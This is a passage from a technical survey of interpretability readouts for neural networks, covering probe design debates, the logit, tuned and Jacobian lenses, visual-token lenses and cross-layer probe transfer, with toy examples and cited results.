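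At layers A and B the frozen readout's loss is almost three times that of a coin flip. If it multiplied the second entry by $k$ instead of 4, its loss there would be $\ln(e^{k/2}+e^{-k/2})$, which is lowest at $k=0$, where it equals the coin flip's. Any confidence therefore makes the loss worse, while the accuracy stays at 50%. On a layer that held $(\text{noise}, -y)$, the readout would be wrong every time, with a loss of 4.018, even though the layer contained the whole answer.

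The frozen readout has the same loss at A and B for different reasons:

| Part of the frozen readout's loss | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall of the linear family | 0.693 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Readout gap | 1.325 | 2.000 | 0 |
| Total | 2.018 | 2.018 | 0.018 |

Re-training the probe removes nearly all of the loss at layer B, but at layer A it only reduces the loss to that of a 50/50 guess, by making the probe's predictions less confident.

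The same example shows how the guarantee for re-training can fail. Suppose a researcher re-trains the linear readout at layer C on two examples, one with each label, and the noise matches the label in both, which happens one time in four. The two entries are then identical in the training data. Gradient descent starting from zero gives each entry a weight of 2, so on new inputs the probe is right when the noise agrees with $y$ and has a score of zero otherwise. Its accuracy is 75% and its loss is 0.356, which is worse than the frozen readout.

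The guarantee can also fail when the training loss differs from the reported score. At layer A, the linear rule "predict +1 only if both signs are +1" is right in three cases out of four, but training on cross-entropy leads to zero weights and therefore 50% accuracy. A frozen readout that used the linear rule would beat the re-trained one on accuracy, though not on loss.

### The dispute over strong and restricted probes

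The probe with two hidden units recovers $y$ from layer A by computing the product itself. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether that counts as a discovery about the layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, start from the premise that if an encoding loses no information, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They infer that high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model has. They therefore prefer probes that do well on the real task and badly on a control task with arbitrary labels. Using a simpler probe barely lowers accuracy on parts of speech. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer 97.3%. The gap is larger when the task is to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, where the simpler probe reached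 89.0% and the one with a hidden layer 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might choose the nonlinear probe in that case.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that hidden states preserve the sentence, but reach the opposite conclusion. Their key premise is that the purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information. A probe's expected loss is never below $H(Y\mid h)$, so $H(Y)$ minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. If the purpose is to estimate that quantity, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, because a better probe gives a tighter bound. At layer A of the toy network, the linear probe's estimate is zero and the nonlinear probe's is 0.97 bits, much closer to the true value of one bit. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

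They point out an awkward consequence of their premise. If every sentence gives BERT different hidden states, those states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, so the researcher knows the result before running the experiment. A perfect probe would reveal facts only about language, not about BERT. They concede that researchers who favor simple probes may have ease of extraction in mind, and they call for a rigorous definition of it without offering one. They claim that nobody had tried to define it, though a footnote mentions a theory by Xu and colleagues, published two months earlier, as a possible exception.

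Hewitt and colleagues later used the same inequality to argue that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. A table that assigned a unique integer to every sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of the sentence, but BERT's representation is more useful. Their conclusion seems right for comparing layers, since a measure that gives every layer the same value can't show where in the network anything happens.

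Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, revise Pimentel's earlier argument. They say that it covered only the limit of unlimited data, in which there is no point in using a pre-trained model. They propose measuring how much information a learner can extract after a given number of examples. Under suitable conditions, this quantity converges to $\mathcal{V}$-information as the data grows. With very little data, BERT's high-dimensional states gave the learner less information than a simple categorical distribution did, because the learner overfitted.

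Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by writing the probe's loss as

$$\text{loss} = H(Y) - I(Y;h) + \text{KL}$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so an expected loss below $H(Y)$ always means that the layer contains information about $Y$. They argue that a low loss can come either from high mutual information or from a low divergence. This overstates the case for a single layer, but the argument works better for comparisons. When one layer has a lower loss than another, either term could be responsible, and if the two layers have equal mutual information, the whole difference must come from the divergence.

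Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that the two camps' criteria for choosing a probe "highly agree". Across more than 10,000 probe configurations, however, the rank correlation between the criteria was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These correlations were about as high as those between accuracy-based and loss-based scores, but they are still weak.

The camps also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe often mislabelled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. They suspect that it combined signs that a word was plural with signs that it was a name, which the linear probe was less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the stronger probe makes fewer errors overall, so the weaker one is more likely to mislead. The total number of errors matters for finding out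 what someone could recover from a layer, but how the probe arrived at its answer matters more for finding out what the model has already computed. Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, for instance in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Four claims about a layer

Saying that a layer "contains" a property can mean at least four things. In the table, the toy network's output head is the linear readout fitted at layer C.

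| Claim | Evidence for it | Layers of the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Any readout beats $H(Y)$ on new data | A, B, C |
| It is linearly available | A re-trained linear probe beats $H(Y)$ | B, C |
| It is in the output's format | The unchanged output head predicts it | C |
| The model uses it | Changing it in the hidden state changes the output | A, B, C |

Information in the output's format is also linearly available, apart from complications due to normalization, and linearly available information is present. The reverse doesn't hold, so if the frozen output head fails to read the information, that is evidence only against its being in the output's format. A network can use information that is present even if it isn't linearly available. For example, the toy network's answer depends on the two signs at layer A, although a linear probe can't detect $y$ there.

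Either kind of probe can read information that the model never uses. *What do your logits know?* calls the distinction between availability and causal use well established, and notes that the residual stream contains information beyond what appears in next-token predictions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites two studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which probes detected features that the model did not use for its task. Information at a middle layer may have no effect on the answer even if it is already in the output's format, because later layers can cancel it.

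High probe accuracy also doesn't show that a property is important to the model. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on wav2vec2, a speech model, and identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. They argue that these scores don't show which property shapes the hidden states more. To compare the two, they reconstructed the hidden states from known features and measured how much worse the reconstruction became without each one. This method is also observational, as they acknowledge, so it can't establish what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

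## Applying a language model's own output head to earlier layers

The output head is the easiest frozen readout to apply to a language model, because it already exists. The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020 and called it the logit lens. The predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer. The method works badly on several later models, and researchers have proposed two main replacements, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. Both apply a separate matrix to each layer's hidden state before the output head. The two lenses often produce different words from the same hidden state, partly because their designers wanted to find out different things.

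### Setting the later layers to zero

The logit lens follows from the additive form of the residual stream. If the sum starts at layer $\ell$ rather than at the embedding, the model's prediction is exactly

$$\text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big)\Big)$$

Replacing the sum with zero gives the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

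Applying the model's output head to an earlier layer gives the model's own prediction if the later layers add nothing. It also does so if they only lengthen the vector without changing its direction, because the normalization removes differences in length.

Two experiments by Belrose and colleagues on Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer language model, make the approximation look less arbitrary. They first compared what each layer adds to the hidden state with the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that makes the prediction worse. At every layer, the addition pointed at least slightly against the gradient in 95% or more of cases, so the layers mostly move the hidden state towards a better prediction. The alignment is weak, with a cosine similarity never larger than 0.05. They also deleted one layer at a time, and only deleting the first greatly increased the model's perplexity, the exponential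 of its average cross-entropy loss. But applying the logit lens at layer 10 deletes 22 layers at once, and many small changes in similar directions can add up to a large one.

### Where the logit lens fails

On the GPT-Neo models, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens recovered little. Keeping the model's last layer in the readout and skipping only the layers in between helped somewhat. Even with this change, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on their example text. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read, probably because the hidden state still contains much of that token's embedding. When this happens, the output gives no information about the next token.

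A less visible problem is bias. Let $p(v)$ be the probability that the model's last layer gives to token $v$, averaged over a large body of text, and let $q_\ell(v)$ be the same average for the logit lens at layer $\ell$. An early layer might reasonably be unsure about each individual word, but an unbiased readout would still predict "the" as often overall as the last layer does. Belrose and colleagues measured the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages:

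$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$$

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the 75-times-larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

The researchers argue that such a bias rules out reading the sequence of predictions as a belief that the model updates on new evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction an observer can predict, since the observer could then profit by betting against the agent. The bias is also a practical problem, whether or not layers have beliefs. If the logit lens underrates "jazz" at every layer but the last few, then in every text that contains "jazz", the model will seem to arrive at the word in a late layer.

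A few entries of the hidden state vector often have far larger variance than the rest, which may partly explain these failures. Because the normalization divides by the standard deviation of all the entries, a few very large ones can shrink the others. These outlier dimensions are unevenly spread over the layers. In Pythia 12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two of them.

The hidden states also change more gradually with depth. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer, which records how the entries vary together, and compared each pair of matrices. With the two outlier dimensions removed, the similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew, and the last layer often differed sharply from those just before it. Belrose and colleagues call this representational drift and suggest that the same feature may have a different direction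 at different layers. The covariances alone don't prove this, because they would also change if later layers added new features and kept the old ones in the same directions, in which case the output head could still read the old ones.

### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for these problems in steps. The first is the learned offset $b_\ell$, which stands in for the later layers' average contribution. Without it, an early hidden state can be unlike anything the output head received in training. The corrected readout is

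$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

An offset can't help with features that change direction. The next step is therefore a matrix $A_\ell$, which can rotate the hidden state into the last layer's coordinates and scale down the outlier dimensions:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ the translator for layer $\ell$. They train it to minimize the average divergence between the model's final prediction $p_L$ and the lens's prediction at the same position:

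$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell))\big]$$

Training starts from the identity map and takes 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Each step uses 262,144 tokens, so a translator trains on about 65 million tokens. These come from validation data rather than the model's training set. The learning rate starts at 1.0, or at 0.25 if the readout keeps the model's last layer, and declines linearly. The researchers clip gradients to a norm of 1 and apply a weight decay of 0.001. Fitting translators for all of a model's layers takes less than an hour on eight A40 GPUs.

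They then scored the lenses on 16.4 million other tokens, using models of up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens had consistently much lower perplexity than the logit lens and far less bias. Its perplexity curves varied less between independently trained models and tended to fall smoothly from layer to layer. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens beat the logit lens whether or not the readout kept the model's last layer, so keeping that layer doesn't replace the translator.

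The tuned lens predictably does better on this measure, because it starts as the logit lens and is then trained on nearly the same objective. Its plausible predictions on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens largely fails, are stronger evidence that it is an improvement. Translators also work fairly well on neighbouring layers and on fine-tuned copies of a model. Belrose and colleagues fitted one lens to LLaMA 13B and another to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and tested both on Vicuna. On general text, the LLaMA lens's divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna lens's. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference.

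The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. The researchers defined an example's prediction depth as the layer after which the top prediction stops changing, and tested whether Pythia 12B had learned examples with greater depth later in training. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks reported. With the logit lens, it was negative on two of them. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. However, the logit lens gave the higher correlation on three tasks.

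### Whether the tuned lens learns anything extra

Belrose and colleagues argue that training doesn't reward a translator for extracting information that the model's final output doesn't reflect. This limits what the lens can learn overall, but it doesn't show at which layer the model has computed that information. Because the target is the final output, training rewards a translator at layer 5 for predicting what layers 6 to 32 will compute.

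In the toy network with layers A, B and C, layer B holds $(y, \text{noise})$, layer C holds $(\text{noise}, y)$, and the output head uses only the second entry. A tuned lens at layer B would learn to swap the entries and return $y$, although the network doesn't make that swap until layer C. Here the swap looks like a change of format, but in a real model it could be a step of reasoning, such as going from a country to its capital, and the loss wouldn't distinguish between the two. At layer A, $y$ is the product of the two entries, which no affine map can compute. Restricting the lens to affine maps therefore limits how much of the later computation it can supply, but it can still supply some.

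The researchers did run a causal check on what the lens relies on. Their method, causal basis extraction, looks for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. The influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ is

$$\sigma(v;f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\text{KL}}(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v)))\big]$$

where $r(h,v)$ replaces the component of $h$ along $v$ with its average over the data. The search finds the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then erase each direction from the model's own hidden states, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the real output changes.

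At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since erasing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

The researchers also tested whether changing the hidden state affects the lens's prediction and the model's in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of the hidden state along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the two predictions. The changes agreed more at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

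These results are good evidence that the tuned lens depends only on features the model uses, but they don't address the objection about timing. Suppose a translator turned the features for "France" directly into "Paris". Erasing those features would change the lens's output and the model's in the same direction, so the lens would pass both tests. It might even do better the more closely it matched the later layers.

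Another of their experiments suggests that the tuned lens's translator itself makes the top tokens more similar to one another. The researchers applied both the logit lens and the tuned lens to the weights of Pythia 125M and scored how similar the top tokens for each weight vector were, as a rough measure of whether they shared a theme. Randomly generated matrices, scored the same way, got about 0.07 with the logit lens and between 0.12 and 0.15 with the tuned lens. A coherent-looking list of tokens is therefore weaker evidence about the weights when it comes from a tuned lens, as the researchers warn.

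### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a matrix that involves no training towards the output. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the last hidden state at the same position and at later ones. The matrix of these effects is a Jacobian, whose entry $(i,j)$ is the change in entry $i$ of the last hidden state per unit of change in entry $j$ of the earlier one. The lens uses the average:

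$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The average covers positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text resembling the pre-training data. The Jacobian for a single prompt reflects both a direction's general tendency to make the model say some word and how that prompt uses the direction. Averaging over many contexts leaves mainly the general tendency. Gurnee and colleagues include later positions because a concept may affect the wording several tokens later. They report that the lens outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 prompts, and that more prompts improved it modestly.

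The published code differs slightly from the formula. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the code sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and that it skips the first 16 positions of every prompt, where hidden states have unusual statistics. The normalization cancels any overall difference in scale, but summing still gives more weight to positions near the start, which have more positions after them.

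Computing the J-lens matrix takes one backward pass for each entry of the hidden state, for every prompt. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication. The J-lens has no offset, so unlike the tuned lens, it can't add a constant that the later layers would have supplied.

### The charge that the tuned lens skips ahead

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens is correlational. In their view, it learns to predict the output from any clues in an early layer, so it "skips ahead" to the answer instead of showing the concepts the model computes on the way. An appendix to their paper compares the three lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layer numbers given as percentages of the model's depth.

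The comparison starts with six prompts, one of which leads the model to the answer "red" by way of the planet Mars. With the J-lens, the top token was first "color", then "Mars", then "red". With the tuned lens, it was "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared lower in the ranking at some layers. The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the faults of the tuned and logit lenses, so the examples don't show how often those faults occur.

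A larger test used six sets of tasks that require the model to compute a known concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next token. The researchers checked whether the concept was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score. To test causal importance, they erased the direction a lens assigns to the concept and measured the change in the model's output, or swapped it for another concept's direction and checked whether the answer changed to match.

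| Test | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the intermediate concept | Best on all six task sets | Close on two sets, well behind on four | Last, with almost nothing on two sets |
| Change in output when the concept's direction is erased (multi-step questions) | About twice that of the others | About half that of the J-lens | About half that of the J-lens |
| Answer changes to match a swapped concept | Substantially more often, in three sizes of model | Less often | Less often |
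| Predicting the model's own next token | Worst through most of the network | In between | Best at every depth |

Each lens does best at what its designers built it for. The tasks exclude concepts that are also the next token, so a lens trained to predict the next token is at a disadvantage. In the two sets where the tuned lens found almost nothing, the next token at the tested position was a full stop or a line break, which a good next-token predictor should rank first. The results support the claim that the tuned lens is a poor tool for seeing intermediate steps, but they don't show that it is bad at predicting the next token.

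The erasure and swap tests provide stronger evidence. They measure how changing the J-lens direction for "Mars", which promotes the word "Mars", affects an output whose likely answer is "red". A large effect suggests that the model uses "Mars" to reach "red". Since the J-lens comes from derivatives of the model's output, one might expect a large effect on the word "Mars" by construction, but this doesn't readily explain a large effect on "red".

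The same appendix explains part of the tuned lens's good perplexity. In the first third of the network, the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens assign to the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and the two lenses gave nearly identical predictions once the tuned lens's offset was removed. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input at these depths. Strictly, only its improvement over the logit lens is independent of the input, because the offset is the same for every text. A constant offset can make common words more likely, which would reduce the kind of bias found in GPT-Neo, but it contains no information about a particular sentence. Low tuned-lens perplexity in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has started to compute the next word there.

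### Averaged derivatives and linear regression

The contrast between a causal lens and a correlational one is less sharp than it seems. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare the J-lens's matrix with the best linear prediction of the last hidden state. Let $h$ be the earlier hidden state and $y = f(h)$ the later one, averaged over the current and following positions. The matrix that predicts $y$ from $h$ with the smallest average squared error is the ordinary regression solution

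$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

A result from statistics known as Stein's lemma states that if $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution and $f$ is reasonably smooth, the average derivative is the same matrix:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1} = W^*$$

Under these conditions, it makes no difference whether a researcher differentiates the model or fits a regression to its hidden states.

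The conditions don't hold exactly in a language model. Hidden states aren't Gaussian, as the outlier dimensions show, and the last hidden state depends on other positions as well as on the earlier hidden state at its own position. Suppose, in one dimension, that the final value is $y = h + c$, where $c$ is what attention later adds from another position. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 1. But if $c$ tends to be about half of $h$, because both depend on the topic of the text, a regression of $y$ on $h$ has a slope of about 1.5. The regression predicts part of $c$ from $h$ before the model has added it, which is one way a trained lens could skip ahead of the model's computation.

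The tuned lens also differs from the J-lens in having an offset, minimizing divergence rather than squared error, and using only the prediction at the current position. The last difference is probably not the main cause of skipping ahead, because Gurnee and colleagues found similar results for several variants of the J-lens. Their template lens, which assigns each word a direction that separates contexts where the model is about to say it from other contexts, also sometimes gave the answer prematurely in early layers. Both the template lens and the tuned lens use a linear predictor fitted to the output, so that is the more likely cause.

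The J-lens can have the same problem. Its matrix includes the effect of all the later layers, averaged over prompts. Averaging removes only the steps that vary from one context to another, so if the later layers perform a linear step in nearly every context, the J-lens performs it too. In the toy network, for example, the average derivative from layer B to layer C is exactly the swap of the two entries.

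Yan and colleagues also suggest why J-lens output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. A linear map can't reproduce the curvature of the later layers, and the average derivative differs from the best linear map to the extent that the hidden states aren't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. This trend fits their explanation, but their formula for the total error adds a squared output error to a squared matrix error, which have different units.

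They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' magnitude. Averaging only the largest 20% raised the average number of layer-position combinations where an intermediate concept reached the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1. Averaging only the largest 1% lowered it to 16.5. They describe the work as unfinished.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe another refinement, the J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which sorts hidden states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each one. It then combines the eight matrices with weights chosen so that the lens displays the labeled intermediate step on a set of practice questions. With only eight trained numbers per layer, compared with millions in a tuned lens, it can learn little about a task. But because the weights were chosen to show intermediate steps, the lens's success at showing them on similar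 questions is less informative.

In an amateur test on the two smallest GPT-2 models, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. This is weak evidence against the J-lens, because the J-lens is also the worst of the three at next-token prediction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test fitted its matrices to between 30 and 150 text sequences. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the few tokens after the next one, which is harder to explain because its average over later positions should help there. The J-lens may need larger models, but a test on two small ones can't show whether it does.

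### Visual tokens

All three lenses express a hidden state through the next-token vocabulary, which may be a poor choice when the position doesn't hold a word. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that also accept images. In these models, a separate vision network turns each image patch into a vector, and a small trained network, the connector, maps this vector into the language model's embedding space. The language model then processes the patch as if it were a token. The paper examines whether the hidden states at these positions correspond to words that describe the patch.

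The researchers trained a tuned lens for each of four models, following the original recipe as closely as they could, and compared it with the logit lens and their own method, LatentLens. To score each lens, they showed GPT-5 the image with a patch marked, along with the lens's top five words, and counted the patch as interpretable if at least one word fitted. GPT-5 and human annotators agreed in 84% of 1,020 cases. The table gives the percentage of interpretable patches, averaged over layers.

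| Language model and vision network | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B and SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B and DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B and SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B and CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens helped slightly on one model and did worse than the logit lens on the other three. On OLMo-7B with CLIP, it improved scores at the early layers, but its score fell by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31, where the logit lens had worked well.

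The training target is a likely cause. Training rewards these models only for predicting the words of the caption, not what follows an image patch. The final prediction at a patch is therefore a by-product, and a tuned lens can reproduce it without describing the picture. For an image containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible continuation. Another possibility is that the tuned lenses had too little training data, since they trained on about 1.15 million visual tokens, compared with 65 million tokens in the original recipe.

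LatentLens compares patches with stored hidden states instead of using the output head. Krojer and colleagues ran nearly 3 million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the hidden states of their words from eight layers. To read a patch, they find the stored hidden states with the highest cosine similarity to it and report the corresponding words. This is also a frozen readout, because it uses the same stored states for every layer. Patches at the input and in the early layers were often most similar to words from the middle layers, around layers 8 to 16, which may be why comparing these patches with the output head finds so little.

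Across 15 models, LatentLens found 68% of patches interpretable and the logit lens 24%. The stored descriptions are all about images, so some of their words might fit a patch by luck. Luck can't explain most of the difference, because LatentLens scored only about 12% after 100 of the connector's 12,000 training steps. For image patches, a low score from the output head is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks a meaning that words can express, and training a translator to match the model's output doesn't fix this problem.

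### Choosing the logit lens on purpose

The logit lens's main weakness is that it doesn't compensate for layers that haven't yet run, but sometimes this is what a researcher wants. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models need more layers for harder problems. They decided against the tuned lens because it does compensate for those layers, and they wanted to know how close a hidden state already is to one from which the output head can read the answer.

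Their problems are short family stories. In a simple one, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete a sentence about how Elizabeth is related to Michael. Harder stories link up to ten relations. The answer is always a single token, such as "daughter", so the model has to find it in one pass through its layers. The researchers tested models with 120 million to 14 billion parameters, using 100 stories of each length.

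In every model, the logit lens began to give family words a very high probability about two-thirds of the way through the network. In several of the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models did not show this difference.

In almost all the models, the probability of family words also dipped in the final layers. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning, which was right on up to 50% of the ten-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank made of underscores. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because the stories weren't in the chat format used in the model's training. A tuned lens would probably have hidden some of this decline, since its training pushes every layer's prediction towards the final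 layer's.

The logit lens finds answers at earlier layers on short stories, but it can't show whether the model worked out the relation sooner or only converted it to the output's format sooner. For more direct evidence, Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, then restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position to see where this brought back the original answer. The models generally used more layers to combine information across positions when the chain of relations was longer. Because this measurement doesn't depend on the output head, it supports the view that longer stories take more computation, not just a later change of format.

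## Using a probe from one layer on another

The output head is one possible frozen readout, and its reference layer is always the last layer. A researcher can also fit a probe at every layer and test each one, unchanged, on all the other layers. The resulting table of scores, called the transfer matrix, includes scores for both re-trained and frozen probes.

### Reading a transfer matrix

Let $T_{ij}$ be the score at layer $j$ of a probe fitted at layer $i$, so that rows are training layers and columns are test layers. The diagonal entries $T_{jj}$ are the scores of the re-trained readout. The rest of row $i$ gives the scores of a single frozen readout, the probe from layer $i$. With layer $i$ as the reference, the readout gap at layer $j$ is

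$$T_{jj} - T_{ij}$$

In the toy network from earlier, layer A holds two signs whose product is the label, B holds (label, noise) and C holds (noise, label). Linear probes give this matrix of accuracies:

| Fitted at | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The probes from A and C both score 50% at layer B, and only the diagonal, where each probe is tested on its own layer, shows that they fail for different reasons. The probe from A learned nothing even on its own layer, so its failure at B is no evidence about B. The probe from C is perfect on its own layer and fails at B because the label is in the other entry there.

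A square block of high scores around the diagonal means that a probe from one layer in the block also works on the others. A row of uniformly low scores suggests a poor probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports such a row in a matrix comparing two models. It aligned Qwen-7B's hidden states with Mistral-7B's, then applied Qwen probes for five safety concepts to four Mistral layers. Probes from Qwen's layer 7 had a mean AUC of 0.59 to 0.63 on each of the four, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for probes from layer 14. The layer-7 probes did no better on Mistral's early layers than on its late ones, so a difference in depth can't explain their low scores.

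### Why transfer is often easier in one direction

Balef and colleagues trained logistic regression probes to predict the class label at each layer of six transformers for tabular data, on 49 two-class tasks. Probes from early layers usually worked better on later layers than later probes did on early ones. The same asymmetry appeared on tasks with more classes, and on regression tasks with a random forest as the probe. They attribute this to later layers keeping the features of earlier layers and adding new ones.

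Suppose an early layer holds two entries, (hint, noise), where the hint agrees with the label 80% of the time, and a later layer replaces the noise with the label. A probe trained on the early layer uses the hint and scores 80% on both layers. A probe trained on the later layer uses the second entry, so it scores 100% on that layer and about 50% on the early one.

The asymmetry alone doesn't prove that new features appeared, because Balef and colleagues also found that the classes generally move further apart with depth. If they only moved apart along the same direction, an early probe would improve on later layers without any new feature, and it would do as well there as a re-trained probe. In the example with the hint, the early probe stays 20 points behind the re-trained one. The useful comparison is therefore between $T_{ij}$ and the diagonal entry in the same column, rather than between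 $T_{ij}$ and $T_{ji}$.

Belrose and colleagues found an asymmetry in the same direction when they applied the tuned lens's translators to layers of Pythia 12B that they were not fitted on. They measured the transfer penalty $L_{ij} - L_{ii}$, where $L_{ij}$ is the cross-entropy loss when the translator from layer $i$ is used at layer $j$. Penalties were low between neighbouring layers. They were higher when a translator was fitted at a layer with the outlier dimensions and tested on a layer without them than when it was fitted and tested the other way round.

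Part of this asymmetry may come from the definition, which subtracts the loss on the training layer. The readout gap subtracts the loss of a translator fitted to the test layer. The two are related by

$$\underbrace{L_{ij} - L_{ii}}_{\text{transfer penalty}} = \underbrace{L_{ij} - L_{jj}}_{\text{readout gap}} + (L_{jj} - L_{ii})$$

The tuned lens's loss tends to fall with depth, so the last term is usually positive when a late translator is tested on an early layer and negative when an early translator is tested on a late layer. The penalties would therefore be higher from late to early even if the readout gaps were the same in both directions. The outlier dimensions probably also contribute to this difference, since a translator fitted where they are present has learned to compensate for them.

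Belrose and colleagues also found a rank correlation of −0.78 between the penalties and the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices. Translators tended to transfer better between layers whose entries vary together in similar ways. But similar covariance doesn't guarantee transfer. In the toy network, layers B and C have identical covariance matrices, because each holds two independent random signs, yet no linear probe transfers between them.

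### Numbers and preferences

Number probes transfer unusually well. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to recover a number between 0 and 999 from the hidden state at its token, in sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Their probe gives each candidate number $r$ the score

$$s_r(h) = \sum_k a_k \sin(\phi_k + f_k r)\,(Wh)_k$$

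where training sets the matrix $W$ and the amplitude $a_k$, phase $\phi_k$ and frequency $f_k$ of each wave. Because the waves cover all 1,000 values, the probe can recognise numbers that were missing from its training data, and the researchers tested it only on such numbers.

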